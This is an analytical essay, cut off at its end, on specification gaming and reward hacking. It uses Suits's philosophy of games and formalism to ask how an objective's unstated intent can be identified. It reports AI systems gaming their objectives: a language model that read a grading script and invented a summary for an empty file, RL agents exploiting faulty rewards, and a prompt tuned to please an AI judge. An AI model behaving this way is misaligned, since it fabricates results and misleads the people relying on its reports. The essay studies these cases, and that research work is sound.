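# What the philosophy of games says about implicit intent in objectives

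## Clever solutions, gamed objectives and the missing test between them

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the outcome its author intended. The term comes from artificial intelligence (AI) research. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined it in roughly these words in *Specification gaming*, a post for the AI laboratory DeepMind, and reported about 60 examples. People do it too, as when a student copies a classmate's homework and hands in the right answers without learning anything.

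Calling such behaviour gaming assumes that the objective included something its wording left out, perhaps a limit on the means or a purpose behind the request. This unstated part is the objective's implicit intent. Philosophers of games have a related dispute about whether a player who stays within the written rules can still cheat, or fail to play the game at all.

Many of the recorded AI cases come from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. An agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a simulated room or a board game, and receives a number, the reward, for what happens there. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, so that the total reward rises. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such cases, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a household robot that earns reward for moving a mug towards the sink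 and loses reward for breaking it. They also imagine a robot that is rewarded for how little clutter is visible, and so could score well by hiding things in the wrong cupboards.

The objective is the state of affairs or score that someone asks for or trains an agent to bring about. The specification is broader and covers everything written or programmed that defines success for the agent. Krakovna and colleagues include the training environment in it, since a simulator bug can open a gap between what is specified and what is intended as easily as a badly chosen formula can. An exploit meets the objective by using such a gap. When the objective is a reward, researchers usually call this reward hacking.

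Language models also game their objectives. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight test settings, five of them unrelated to coding. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was summarising a set of articles and found one of the files empty. It read the grading script, which checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of the missing article. Training seems to be part of the cause. In four pairs of open models, the version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed the specification 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor.

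### The flipped brick and Move 37

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The agent learned nothing from a reward for the finished stack alone, because random movement almost never produces a stack. So they added smaller rewards for steps along the way. The agent received one of these when the brick was at least three centimetres above the table. They reasoned that the brick could reach that height only if the arm was holding it.

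In an early version, the program measured from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the agent flipped the brick over to collect the grasping reward. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm was not touching it, and flipping the brick put that face on top. Popov and colleagues mention the flip in passing, as one of several mistakes in designing the reward. Their eventual policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 random starts.

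Krakovna and colleagues compare this with a move in the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line of the board. Go players learn from childhood to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line. David Silver of the AlphaGo team, whose recollections Dharna and colleagues reprint, said some players thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and human players have since adopted the idea.

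Both solutions surprised the experts, did well on the quantity the designers had specified, and broke no rules. Move 37 went against the maxims of good play, but the rules of Go allow it, and the Lego specification did not rule out a flip.

Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by what the designers wanted, so the distinction helps only someone who already knows that. They consider AlphaGo's specification correct, since its designers wanted it to win, and the Lego reward faulty. They also concede that such solutions lie on a spectrum and that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

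Two cases from Dharna and colleagues show that an agent's behaviour alone may do little to distinguish a clever solution from a gamed objective. In the first, a DeepMind team trained an agent to control the magnets of a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. The agent kept the plasma stable for two seconds, partly by using coils that the physicists had installed for another purpose. The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy but asked the team never to use it again, because it strained the machine. The team then removed the agent's access to those coils.

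In the second case, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to search for quantum-optics experiments and gave it parts that Krenn thought could produce an entangled state of at most nine dimensions. The program returned a design that produced one with ten. After some days of discussion, Krenn recognised that the design used a technique from the early 1990s that nobody had connected with this kind of entanglement, and the group published the result as a discovery.

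Each program used laboratory equipment in a way its designers had not foreseen, and each crossed a limit that someone had assumed but not written down. One limit protected an expensive machine, and the other was a wrong guess about physics. An optimizer cannot take that difference into account unless someone has included it in the specification.

### The formal definition and its missing input

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare two reward functions, that is, two formulas for handing out reward. The true reward measures what the designer really wants, and the proxy is what the agent trains on. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect, with later rewards discounted. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set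 contains policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy assigns 1 to a clean attic and 0 to the other two rooms.

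| Policy: rooms cleaned | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Attic only | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |

If a robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, it gains a point of proxy reward but loses a point of true reward, so the proxy and true rewards are a hackable pair. If it instead switches to cleaning all three rooms, it also gains one point of proxy reward, and the owner is better off. Training on the proxy encourages both changes equally.

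A proxy can omit something and still be safe. If the proxy also rewards the bedroom, its column becomes 1, 1, 2. Then no switch between these policies, or between any of the eight possible choices of rooms, raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

That safety no longer holds if the robot can act partly at random. A policy that always cleans the kitchen, never cleans the bedroom, and cleans the attic nine times in ten has an expected proxy reward of 0.9 and an expected true reward of 1.9. Switching to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must rank policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. They also show that useful exceptions exist for finite lists of policies, under a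 condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) has since corrected.

So nearly every proxy is hackable in this sense, which makes the label less informative than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and they stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly notes that knowing a pair is hackable is not enough to predict whether the trained policy will be good, bad or disastrous.

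The main later refinement, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), defines hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under that policy, which excludes rewards unrelated to the goal. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was total commuting time, counted as a negative number. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could flow freely. The proxy rose, while the true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380. Requiring the true reward to fall below a baseline as the proxy rises is closer to what people mean by hacking than requiring only that the proxy rank two possible policies in the wrong order.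 But whether a policy counts as hacking then depends on the baseline. A robot that cleans only the attic is hacking if its predecessor cleaned the bedroom and kitchen, but not if its predecessor cleaned nothing.

Some exploits do not lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system whose revised prompt raised an AI judge's approval of its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The prompt had adopted vocabulary the judge tended to approve, and the system's precision at finding defects did not change. The flipped brick is arguably similar, because an arm that flips the brick scores higher than one that stays still but builds no more of the stack.

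A more basic problem with both definitions is that applying them requires already knowing the true reward. If the owner in the table's example had rented the bedroom and kitchen to tenants and wanted only the attic cleaned, the true column would read 0, 1, 1, the same as the proxy column, and no change of policy would be a hack. Only the owner's wishes would have changed, and the definition gives no method for finding out what they are.

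*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the true objective as something unobserved that captures what developers actually want, and Wahi calls the true reward an idealization. Laidlaw and colleagues ran into this problem in an experiment on language models, where they used a large learned reward model as the true reward. They did not train on it directly because they had found that, with enough optimization, a model could hack it too. Calling that hacking requires some further standard of a good answer, which their formulas did not contain.

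People who build tests for gaming usually avoid this difficulty by deciding beforehand what is intended. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as gaming if it scores highly and the model's developers or users did not intend it, and they design each setting so that the unintended action is easy to recognise. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known exploits in a task and uses a program to detect their use. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds in the gap between proxy and true reward from the start, on the grounds that researchers usually discover such gaps after the fact.

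These are sensible ways to measure how often models game a task whose intent is clear. Gaming is harder to detect when nobody has planted the answer. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, checked solutions against hidden tests. Some honest attempts failed those tests and some solutions passed without solving the problem, so people had to read the code and judge.

### Why games, and four answers

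Games are a promising place to look for the missing standard because they make the same elements easy to see. A game has a stated goal, such as getting a ball into a hole, and forbids shortcuts to it, such as carrying the ball there by hand. The philosopher Bernard Suits based his definition of playing a game on this feature. Nguyen argues in *Games and the Art of Agency* that game designers designate goals and abilities for the player. An engineer setting up a task does something similar by picking a reward and a set of available actions.

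The philosophy of sport also addresses this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) dates the field to the 1970s and counts the ethics of cheating among its concerns. In the field's hard cases, the goal is public and the rules are in print, but informed people still disagree about whether somebody played properly. Some of the best-known AI cases also happened in games, including one where a boat circled for points instead of finishing its race. How far the field's answers apply to other tasks is a separate question. Krakovna and colleagues themselves regard an exploit as a good sign when the aim is only to test a learning algorithm.

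Philosophers have proposed four main answers to what decides whether someone is really playing a game, and really winning it. Formalists say the constitutive rules decide. These rules make the game possible by forbidding the most efficient means to its goal. Others say the written rules are incomplete without the game's ethos, the shared and mostly unwritten customs by which a community applies them. Interpretivists, also called broad internalists, hold that a game includes whatever principles make the best sense of its rules and its point. The fourth view is that the designer's intention decides.

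## Suits's definition of playing a game

Suits worked out his definition in two papers and then defended it in a book, *The Grasshopper* (1978). He was arguing against Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that the things people call games have nothing in common beyond a network of overlapping resemblances. *The Ludic Background of Constitutive Rules in Bernard Suits* (Kobiela, 2018) recounts Suits's complaint that Wittgenstein had decided this beforehand without looking. The definition bears on gamed objectives because it explains how a goal can include a limit on the means of reaching it.

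Suits (1967), in *What Is a Game?*, starts from the common view that playing games is different from working. He treats work as technical activity, in which a person seeks the most efficient available means to a goal. So perhaps people who play games choose inefficient means on purpose. For example, runners go around a track to reach a finish line, although they could get there sooner by cutting across the infield.

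Poker seems to refute this. A player who gets richer during the evening by collecting a hundred-dollar debt from a friend, or by hitting somebody on the head and taking their money, has not won at poker, because winning means gaining money by means the rules permit. A sensible player picks the most efficient of those means. For example, the rules allow someone with a pair and an ace to keep or discard the ace, and one of these is usually the better play. Trying to win at poker therefore fits the description of technical activity after all.

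Golfers want to get the ball into the holes in the fewest strokes, and a stroke is a swing with a club, so placing the ball by hand would not achieve their goal. Golf looks like a more promising example of inefficiency only if the goal is just to get a ball into a hole, which would be easier by hand than with a stick from several hundred yards away. A golfer who pursues the actual goal with perfect efficiency is still playing golf, and would not be playing it any more by becoming sloppy.

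Both examples suggest that in a game the rules are part of the goal. People who want a golf trophy may get it by lying about their score, but on Suits's view they have not won the game. Later philosophers disagree about this.

### Three attempts to save Professor Snooze

To test whether this connection between rules and ends is what makes something a game, Suits imagines Professor Snooze asleep on a campus lawn beneath a man-eating plant. A passer-by runs across the grass, ignoring a sign that forbids it, and saves him. The rescuer has two separate ends, saving a life and obeying a rule, and gives up the less important one.

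Suppose the rescuer's only end was to save Snooze without walking on the grass. He might run to the athletics building, sign out a vaulting pole to prod Snooze awake, come back too late, and remark that at least he had played the game. Suits thinks this is not really a game and only looks like one because a lawn matters so little compared with a life.

He therefore changes the rule. Professor Threat is about to murder Snooze, and the rescuer has a loaded pistol but is deeply committed to a rule against killing. The rescuer runs to wrest the weapon from Threat's hand but arrives too late, and Snooze dies. The rescuer's end again included a rule, because it was to save Snooze without killing anyone, but nobody would call this a game. Much moral conduct has the same form, so including a rule in the end cannot be enough to make an activity a game.

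One could reply that the rule against killing is ultimate, whereas a player can always put something else above the rules of a game. Suits answers with a racing driver who runs over a child to avoid being disqualified for swerving off the track, and a golfer named George whose golf leaves his wife and six children destitute. Their priorities are repugnant, but both are still playing a game.

Suits concludes that a game must limit the means players can use. We can tell that a high jumper is playing a game because he refuses to use a ladder or a catapult to get over the bar. If he refuses to jump because the bar stands at the edge of a precipice, that shows only that high jumping is not the most important thing in life.

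In the last version of the story, the rescuer again has a pistol within reach. This rescuer does not feel bound by any rule against killing and has no other reason to spare Threat, but still decides to use only non-lethal means. Suits counts this attempt as a game. The limit is arbitrary, but the rescuer may adopt it in order to make a certain activity possible.

An onlooker could not tell this player from the moral rescuer, because each has a pistol, leaves it unused and tries to save Snooze some other way. They differ only in their reasons for not using the pistol.

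### The labyrinth and the road to C

Suits calls a reason for obeying a rule external when it comes from outside the activity the rule makes possible. A politician who refuses to lie to win an election has an external reason, and so did the rescuer who believed killing was wrong.

Suits's clearest illustration is a labyrinth with paper walls. Suppose a man wants to be outside it without damaging the walls. If a friend arrived in a helicopter, he would accept a lift. Now suppose he wants to get out "labyrinthically", as Suits puts it, by accepting the conditions that the labyrinth imposes. Then he would decline the lift. Because the helicopter leaves the walls intact, only someone who wanted the obstacle for the sake of the activity would have a reason to refuse.

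*The Elements of Sport* (Suits, 1973) adds cases from war and daily life in which people avoid an effective means because of its further consequences. Nations have held back from using nuclear weapons, although these win battles more efficiently than conventional ones, and people don't cure toothaches by cutting off their heads. Runners face no such danger in crossing the infield, and they stay off it only because a rule forbids it. Suits calls this the "bureaucratic justification" and thinks that, outside games, it is the worst reason anyone could give for avoiding something.

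He then tells a story about two travellers. Smith wants to get from A to C, and the quickest way is through B. Someone in authority tells him that B is safe but that a rule forbids going through it on the way to C. Smith grumbles but obeys, and starts a petition to revoke the rule. He asks Jones, who is also going from A to C, to sign it, but Jones refuses. Smith wants to be at C because there is a good concert there, whereas Jones has no particular interest in being at C. Jones wants to get from A to C without going through B, and to do it before Robinson does. He realises that whoever told Smith about the rule must have thought Smith was in the race.

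Smith and Jones have the same destination and obey the same rule, so the instruction "go from A to C, but not through B" describes what both are doing. Revoking the rule would help Smith but destroy Jones's activity, and nothing in the instruction shows which effect revoking it would have.

### Four elements and three goals

The argument about golf leaves a difficulty for Suits, who wants to define games by rules that restrict the means to an end. If that end is winning, the rules have no means to exclude, because a player cannot win by breaking them. He concludes that the rules must restrict the means to some other end. In chess, this end is an arrangement of the pieces that immobilises the opponent's king. A player could bring it about by sliding a knight along a diagonal, which the rules forbid.

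By 1973 Suits had names for these ends, built on *ludus*, the Latin for game. A long-distance runner might truthfully give any of three answers when someone asks what the purpose of entering a race is:

- To cross the finish line ahead of the others. This is the prelusory goal, a specific achievable state of affairs that one can describe independently of the game.
- To win. This is the lusory goal, which one can describe only in terms of the game.
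- To take part in a race. Suits counts this as a goal in the runner's life, like wealth or glory, and strictly speaking no part of the game.

A player can achieve one of these goals without the others. A runner who cuts across the infield may cross the line first without winning, and a runner who follows the rules may take part fully and finish last.

Lusory means are the means that the rules permit for reaching the prelusory goal. Shooting a boxer through the head would put him down for the count of ten, but it is not a means of winning the match. Constitutive rules prohibit the most efficient means to the prelusory goal. Together, these rules and the goal set out everything a person must do to count as playing the game.

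The inventor of a game has to judge how much to forbid. Golf would leave little to play if the rules allowed a ball that homed in on the hole. Rules can also forbid so much that nobody can play, as in a race where runners must stay on the track but the finish line is off it.

Suits separates constitutive rules from rules of skill, such as keeping one's eye on the ball or not trumping a partner's ace. Breaking a rule of skill usually means playing badly, but on Suits's account, breaking a constitutive rule means not playing the game. Kobiela points out that constitutive rules exclude the most efficient means, while rules of skill recommend the most efficient of those that are left. AlphaGo's Move 37 went against a rule of skill.

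Rules that carry a fixed penalty fit neither description. A hockey player who breaks one is still playing, and may be playing well, since the advantage is sometimes worth the penalty. Suits treats such rules as extensions of the constitutive rules, which establish the penalty and its consequences. An engineer who writes a prohibition into a reward as a deduction creates a similar rule. The household robot that loses reward for breaking a mug can still gain overall if breaking it earns more reward elsewhere than the deduction takes away.

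The last element is the lusory attitude, which Suits defines as the knowing acceptance of constitutive rules just so that the activity they make possible can take place. In his half of *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas), Thomas Hurka shows why the definition needs this element. A farmer who harvests a field by hand because he cannot afford a machine is using an inefficient means, but he is not playing a game, because he would much rather have the machine.

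Suits combines the four elements into a full definition. People play a game when they try to bring about a specific state of affairs using only the means that certain rules permit. The rules must exclude more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, and the players must accept the rules just because they make the activity possible. Suits also offers a shorter version, "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", which he calls only approximately accurate.

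### A test for objectives

Suits's definition can be used to test any objective, including those outside games. The first step is to describe the objective as a state of affairs, without saying how to bring it about. The second is to ask whether anything rules out a more efficient means. If something does, the third is to ask whether the reason comes from outside the activity or whether the activity itself needs the restriction.

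| Does anything exclude a more efficient means? | Why? | Kind of activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | | Technical activity | Putting a ball into a hole by hand |
| No, but it is out of reach | Circumstances | Technical activity with poor tools | Harvesting by hand for want of a machine |
| Yes | An external reason | Technical or moral activity within limits | Leaving the labyrinth without damaging its walls |
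| Yes | A rule whose reason the person does not know | Technical activity under an imposed rule | Smith's journey from A to C |
| Yes | Only because the activity needs it | Game | Leaving the labyrinth "labyrinthically" |

The answers determine the value of an unexpected shortcut. If nothing excludes the shortcut, it is good work. If it is excluded for an external reason, its value depends on whether it harms what the limit protects. Tearing through the paper walls gets the man out but damages the walls, whereas the helicopter gets him out without damaging anything, and he is glad of it. In a game, every shortcut past the obstacle defeats the purpose, even if it is otherwise harmless.

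This helps distinguish the two laboratory cases, which looked alike. The strain on the tokamak was an external reason to keep the agent off certain coils, so the physicists could have welcomed another surprising strategy that avoided the strain. Krenn's wrong guess did not rule anything out, so the program did no harm by going beyond it.

The test requires knowing the reasons, which are facts about people that an agent's behaviour may not reveal. Smith is a difficult case because he knows the rule but not the reason for it, so he cannot tell whether anyone would mind if he flew over B. A programmer who adds a prohibition to a task without giving the reason puts an agent in a similar position.

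The test also depends on how one states the goal. If the goal of golf is to get a ball into a hole, the rules exclude an easier way of doing so. But if the goal is to use the fewest strokes, the rules exclude nothing that would help, and golf again counts as a technical activity. Suits therefore needs to state a game's goal without mentioning the means, and critics have doubted that this is possible for every game.

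### Whether every game has a prelusory goal

Chess is the usual counterexample to Suits's definition, which requires a game to have a prelusory goal, one that people can describe independently of the game. In Kobiela's account of the objection, the goal in chess is to immobilise the opponent's king "in terms of the rules of chess". That description includes the rules, so chess has no prelusory goal. But chess is certainly a game, so the definition is too narrow.

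Suits replied that the rules of chess can be used descriptively, to define a state of affairs such as checkmate, and prescriptively, to lay down a procedure for reaching it. Anyone can arrange the pieces in checkmate without playing a game, and the position is still checkmate under the rules in their descriptive use. So the prelusory goal of chess is independent of any particular game of chess, though it depends on chess as an institution, the body of meanings and practices that surround the game.

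This answers the objection as it stands but weakens the original claim, which some critics think is too great a concession. Vossen (2008), in *Chess is Not a Game*, distinguishes a game from the idea of a game. She finds prelusory goals only in games that people are playing, and concludes that chess is not a game.

In *A Critique of Suits' (Alleged) Counterexample to Wittgenstein's Position on the Definability of "Game"*, Johnson and Hudecki (2020) side with the earlier critics Schneider and Butcher on chess. They also find no independent goal in Ring Around the Rosie and no rules in a simple game of catch. They think any written rules for catch would only describe what the players were already doing, and that no one can cheat at it. They also think it odd to describe a high jumper as jumping instead of using a ladder.

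Suits's answer to such cases was that people misapply the word "game". He thought they call ring-a-ring-a-roses a game although it is not one, just as they speak of the sun rising although the Earth turns. They also fail to call foot races games, although these meet his definition. Birse (2024), in *Reconstituting Constitutive Rules*, objects that Suits is inconsistent, sometimes appealing to what any competent speaker already means by "game" and sometimes correcting the speakers.

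Hurka argues in *Games and the Good* that a few counterexamples would not matter much, as long as the definition picks out something unified, interesting and close to what people mean by "game". That standard is enough for this report, because whether catch counts as a game has little bearing on objectives. It matters more whether goals with limits on the means work as Suits described, and the examples of golf, the labyrinth and the two travellers give good reason to think that many do.

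Suits treated all sports as games in 1973, but according to Kobiela he later accepted that his definition does not cover diving and gymnastics, where judges compare a performance with an ideal. A gymnast who stumbles on landing breaks a rule of skill and loses points, but has not taken a forbidden shortcut to a separate goal. An objective of doing something well can therefore lack the structure that the test checks for.

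Borge (2024), in *Rethinking the notion of prelusory goal*, makes the most radical proposal, which is to give up Suits's notion of a prelusory goal for sport altogether. Borge thinks people's goal before a sporting event is to have an event to take part in, experience and enjoy, and that this goal continues to guide them during it. This resembles the goal of taking part that Suits placed outside the game. If Borge is right, athletes may have a reason, as athletes, to avoid legal tactics that would ruin the event.

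### Goals picked out by description

Another objection accepts Suits's conditions but denies that they are jointly sufficient. It relies on the fact that people can pick out a goal either directly or by a description. Suppose one runner aims to cross this white line on the track, and another aims to cross the line that lies 100 metres from the start. Normally these are the same line. But if a groundsman mistakenly painted it at 90 metres, the runners had different goals all along, and only the first achieves hers by crossing the painted line.

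A person can also have a goal under a description that barely explains it. For example, some older children are playing a game in which they try to cross a courtyard without touching the dark tiles. A small child wants to do whatever they are trying to do and accepts whatever rules they accept, just to join in. The child copies their steps and by luck crosses without touching a dark tile. In a sense, the child meets all of Suits's conditions, because the child has a goal, keeps to the permitted means and accepts the rules for the sake of the activity. But the child has no idea what the goal or the rules are, and so seems to be mimicking a game rather than playing one.

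The obvious fix is to add a condition about knowledge. Players need enough access to the goal and the permitted means for these to reliably guide what they do. They don't need to know all the rules by heart, since they can consult a rulebook or a referee. In *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude*, Reiland makes a related point about games so complicated that only the officials fully understand the rules, and refers to Schwengerer for further discussion of what players must know.

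Anyone who words an objective faces the same choice. With the faulty Lego reward, the designers in effect specified the goal directly, as a brick face at a certain height, which gave the agent something definite to act on. They could instead have asked for whatever they would count as grasping the brick, by whatever means they would accept. No exploit could satisfy that wording, because it refers to their intentions. But putting the implicit intent into words helps only if the agent can find out what the words refer to. An agent with no way to do so would be as badly off as the child in the courtyard.

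### Players who have no choice

The lusory attitude seems to require that people play willingly. Reiland offers a counterexample from the television series *Squid Game*, in which people deep in debt play children's games for an enormous prize. In one game, Red Light, Green Light, they must cross a line, moving only when a doll calls "green light". Guards shoot anyone who moves at the wrong time. Reiland argues that the contestants are playing the game, but not voluntarily, since they accept its rules on pain of death.

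Reiland therefore moves the attitude from the players to whoever imposes the rules. It is enough that someone imposes them solely because they make the activity possible. Usually the players impose the rules themselves, but in *Squid Game* the director does it for them.

Hurka had also proposed counterexamples, and Reiland uses the revised condition to address two of them. In one, a driver keeps to a limit of 60 kilometres an hour only to avoid a ticket. This is not a game, because the authorities imposed the limit for safety. In the other, students sit a closed-book exam, trying to give correct answers under rules that forbid the easiest way of finding them. Reiland accepts that this is a game, and attributes its strangeness to the fact that it would not be an exam unless a teacher imposed the rules.

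Another case is harder for the revised definition. A gunman forces someone to clean a car with a toothbrush. The task has a goal and a rule against efficient means, yet Reiland agrees that it is not a game, because nobody can win or lose. It would become a game if two people had to race and only the faster one survived. But winning and losing are not among Reiland's three conditions, so the definition seems to need a fourth condition to exclude the solitary cleaner.

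Suits's definition may not need the revision. The word "voluntary" occurs only in his short version. The full definition requires players to accept the rules because the rules make the activity possible, but it allows any reason for wanting the activity. Hurka's example in *Games and the Good* is a professional golfer who cares only about money. He accepts the rules in order to play golf, and plays golf to be paid, so he has the lusory attitude. A contestant who accepts the rules in order to play, and plays to stay alive, seems to have it too.

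The two versions differ over people who never accept the rules as rules of a game. Suppose Smith is trying to reach C before Robinson because they both want the last concert ticket there. He avoids B because the organisers of a race, mistaking him for a racer, have told him that he must. They made that rule only so that there could be a race. Smith appears to meet all three of Reiland's conditions, so he would count as running in a race that he has never heard of. On Suits's original definition he is not in the race, because he does not accept the rule as a rule of a game.

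The difference matters for a trained agent, whose designers choose both its goal and its limits. On Reiland's view, the designers' reasons for a limit can make the task a game whatever the agent's attitude. Suits also requires the agent to accept the limit for the sake of the activity.

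## The view that the rules contain everything

On Suits's account, a runner who cuts across the infield cannot win the race, because anyone who breaks a constitutive rule has stopped playing. The general view behind this is formalism, which holds that constitutive rules define a game and so determine what counts as playing it, making a move in it and winning it. In its strictest form, formalism holds that the rules are all there is to a game. An objective would then contain only what its rules state, and an agent that followed them could not violate any implicit intent.

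### Rules that create the acts they govern

The best argument for formalism starts from acts that could not exist without rules. John Rawls made the case in 1955 with examples from baseball. Anyone can throw a ball, run, or swing a shaped piece of wood, but nobody can steal a base or strike out unless the practice of baseball exists. Rawls also imagined a batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on this occasion. People would take this as a joke, since a player cannot treat the rules as advice to weigh case by case.

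Most later writers use John Searle's distinction, described in *Constitutive Rules*, between regulative rules, which govern behaviour that already exists, and constitutive rules, which make new behaviour possible. Table manners regulate eating, which people did before there were manners, whereas the rules of chess made castling possible. According to García-Carpintero's *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds*, Searle thought constitutive rules often have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, sliding a piece of wood diagonally across a board counts as moving a bishop in chess.

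Suits had a narrower idea, that constitutive rules forbid the most efficient means to a goal. The chess rule that bishops move diagonally fits both ideas, because it defines a bishop's move and also blocks quicker routes to checkmate. If a bishop's move is diagonal by definition, a player who pushes the bishop straight up the board has only moved a piece of wood, without making any chess move, legal or illegal.

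### The logical incompatibility thesis

The logical incompatibility thesis extends this reasoning from single moves to whole games. In William Morgan's wording of 1987, a person who resorts to cheating cannot win a game or even compete in it. Suits had given the argument twenty years earlier, and it has four steps:

1. Nobody wins a game without playing it.
2. Nobody plays a game without obeying its constitutive rules.
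3. A cheat breaks a constitutive rule.
4. Therefore a cheat is not playing the game and cannot win it.

Step 2 does not specify how long the cheat stops playing. *Pre-Game Cheating and Playing the Game* (Wolf-Root, 2018) describes a golfer who nudges her ball a millimetre closer to the hole with her foot. Wolf-Root finds it obvious that she is not playing golf at that moment, though she may be playing just before and just after. Suits defined playing a game, so one illegal act need not turn the whole round into something else. This is plausible, but it weakens the argument. If the golfer was playing for all but one second of the afternoon, the argument needs a further premise to show that she cannot have won.

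Michael Ridge objects with the case of a chess player whose first two moves are illegal. Under the rules of FIDE, the international chess federation, that player loses the game and rating points, whereas a default would not affect the rating. It seems odd that anyone could lose a game they never played. Wolf-Root replies with the case of a sprinter who never enters the stadium. Officials have to decide who goes through to the final, so for that purpose they treat the absent sprinter as having lost the heat. An official result can therefore be a poor guide to whether somebody played.

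### Two ways for a rule to define a move

García-Carpintero defends formalism by giving up step 2. The argument depends on castling, a chess move in which the king and a rook both move in one turn. The rules forbid castling while the king is in check, and the definition of castling can include this prohibition in two ways.

Under what García-Carpintero calls descriptive formalism, a move counts as castling only if the king is not in check, so castling out of check is impossible by definition. Under normative formalism, a move counts as castling only if players are forbidden to make it while the king is in check. The prohibition is still part of the definition, but a player who violates it has castled, though wrongly. García-Carpintero takes the idea from Timothy Williamson's theory of assertion, which holds that people must assert only what they know. Somebody who breaks that rule by lying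 has still made an assertion.

The regulations of chess count against descriptive formalism, even though chess is supposed to be the game that suits the view best. Descriptive formalism implies that people are not playing chess in two cases where the regulations let the game continue. If American tournament players discover an illegal move from more than ten moves back, the move stands and they carry on. If players following FIDE's laws find that they set the board up the wrong way round, they transfer the position to a correctly placed board and continue.

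Some violations do end a game. A batter who has struck out but refuses to leave, insisting on another strike, is no longer playing baseball. On García-Carpintero's account, players must commit to being answerable to the rules. A cheat can break a rule and still keep that commitment, but the batter has abandoned it.

García-Carpintero also complains that people attack a version of formalism that nobody holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the philosophy of sport describes formalism as the view that written rules alone make up a game. In a note to *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds*, he rejects this description because it confuses a game with the blueprint for one. Even Suits required players to have the lusory attitude, which a rulebook cannot supply.

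The complaint is fair, but García-Carpintero's defence concedes that moral or prudential reasons can outweigh a rule, and that a community puts rules in force for the sake of some goal. Normative formalism is a good account of what castling is, but it does not support the claim that an objective contains only what is written down.

### Whatever the program permits

Competitive video-game players come closer to the view that García-Carpintero calls a straw man, though they put the program in place of the rulebook. The best-known advocate of their version is David Sirlin, a tournament player of the fighting game Street Fighter. His book *Playing to Win* has appeared in the newcomers' sections of many game forums.

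In the chapter *Introducing...the Scrub*, Sirlin criticizes players who lose because they follow rules they made up. In Street Fighter, a throw damages an opponent even when the opponent is blocking. Scrubs call throws "cheap" because they think blocking should protect them from everything. Sirlin answers that the throw exists to beat players who keep blocking. In his view, those who refuse to use it are playing their own variant of the game and should expect to lose to people playing the real one.

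*How Far Should You Go to Win?* extends this to bugs. Sirlin thinks an expert should use any move that is legal in a tournament, whether or not the designer intended it. He says that working out the designer's wishes is not the player's job, that "the player is never at fault", and that complaints should go to the tournament's organisers.

One reason for this attitude is that players are bad at judging which tactics ruin a game. *What Should Be Banned?* gives the example of Super Puzzle Fighter II Turbo, in which players clear coloured blocks to dump more blocks on their opponent. A special piece, the diamond, clears every block of one colour at once but is meant to produce a weaker attack. Because of a bug, players who know a trick get a stronger attack instead, and it is almost impossible to beat them without using the trick too. But both players receive a diamond every twenty-fifth piece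 and can cancel each other's attacks, so experts still have a good game, which they would not have discovered if the trick had been banned on the first day.

The other reason is that unwritten limits are hard to guess. In the online game World of Warcraft, a player chased by a monster is allowed to wade into a lake where the monster cannot follow and wait for it to give up. The program also lets a player step out of the monster's line of sight, so that it struggles to reach him while his friends kill it, but a player who does this risks suspension. Sirlin presents the two cases as a quiz, and players seem unlikely to pass it without being told the answers.

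Speedrunners, who compete to finish a video game in the shortest time, often avoid arguing over the real way to play by keeping separate categories. A run that skips half the game by slipping through a wall may hold the record in a category that accepts glitches but be invalid in a "glitchless" one. The community still has to agree on what counts as a glitch, and it can't use what the program permits as the test, because the program permits every glitch.

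### One move, two sets of rules

Suppose a fault in an online chess program lets a player castle out of check. Reiland observes in *Constitutive Rules* that computer chess normally makes illegal moves impossible, but this program accepts the move, redraws the board and starts the opponent's clock. The move is illegal under FIDE's written laws, but under the code it is an ordinary move that other players would benefit from learning.

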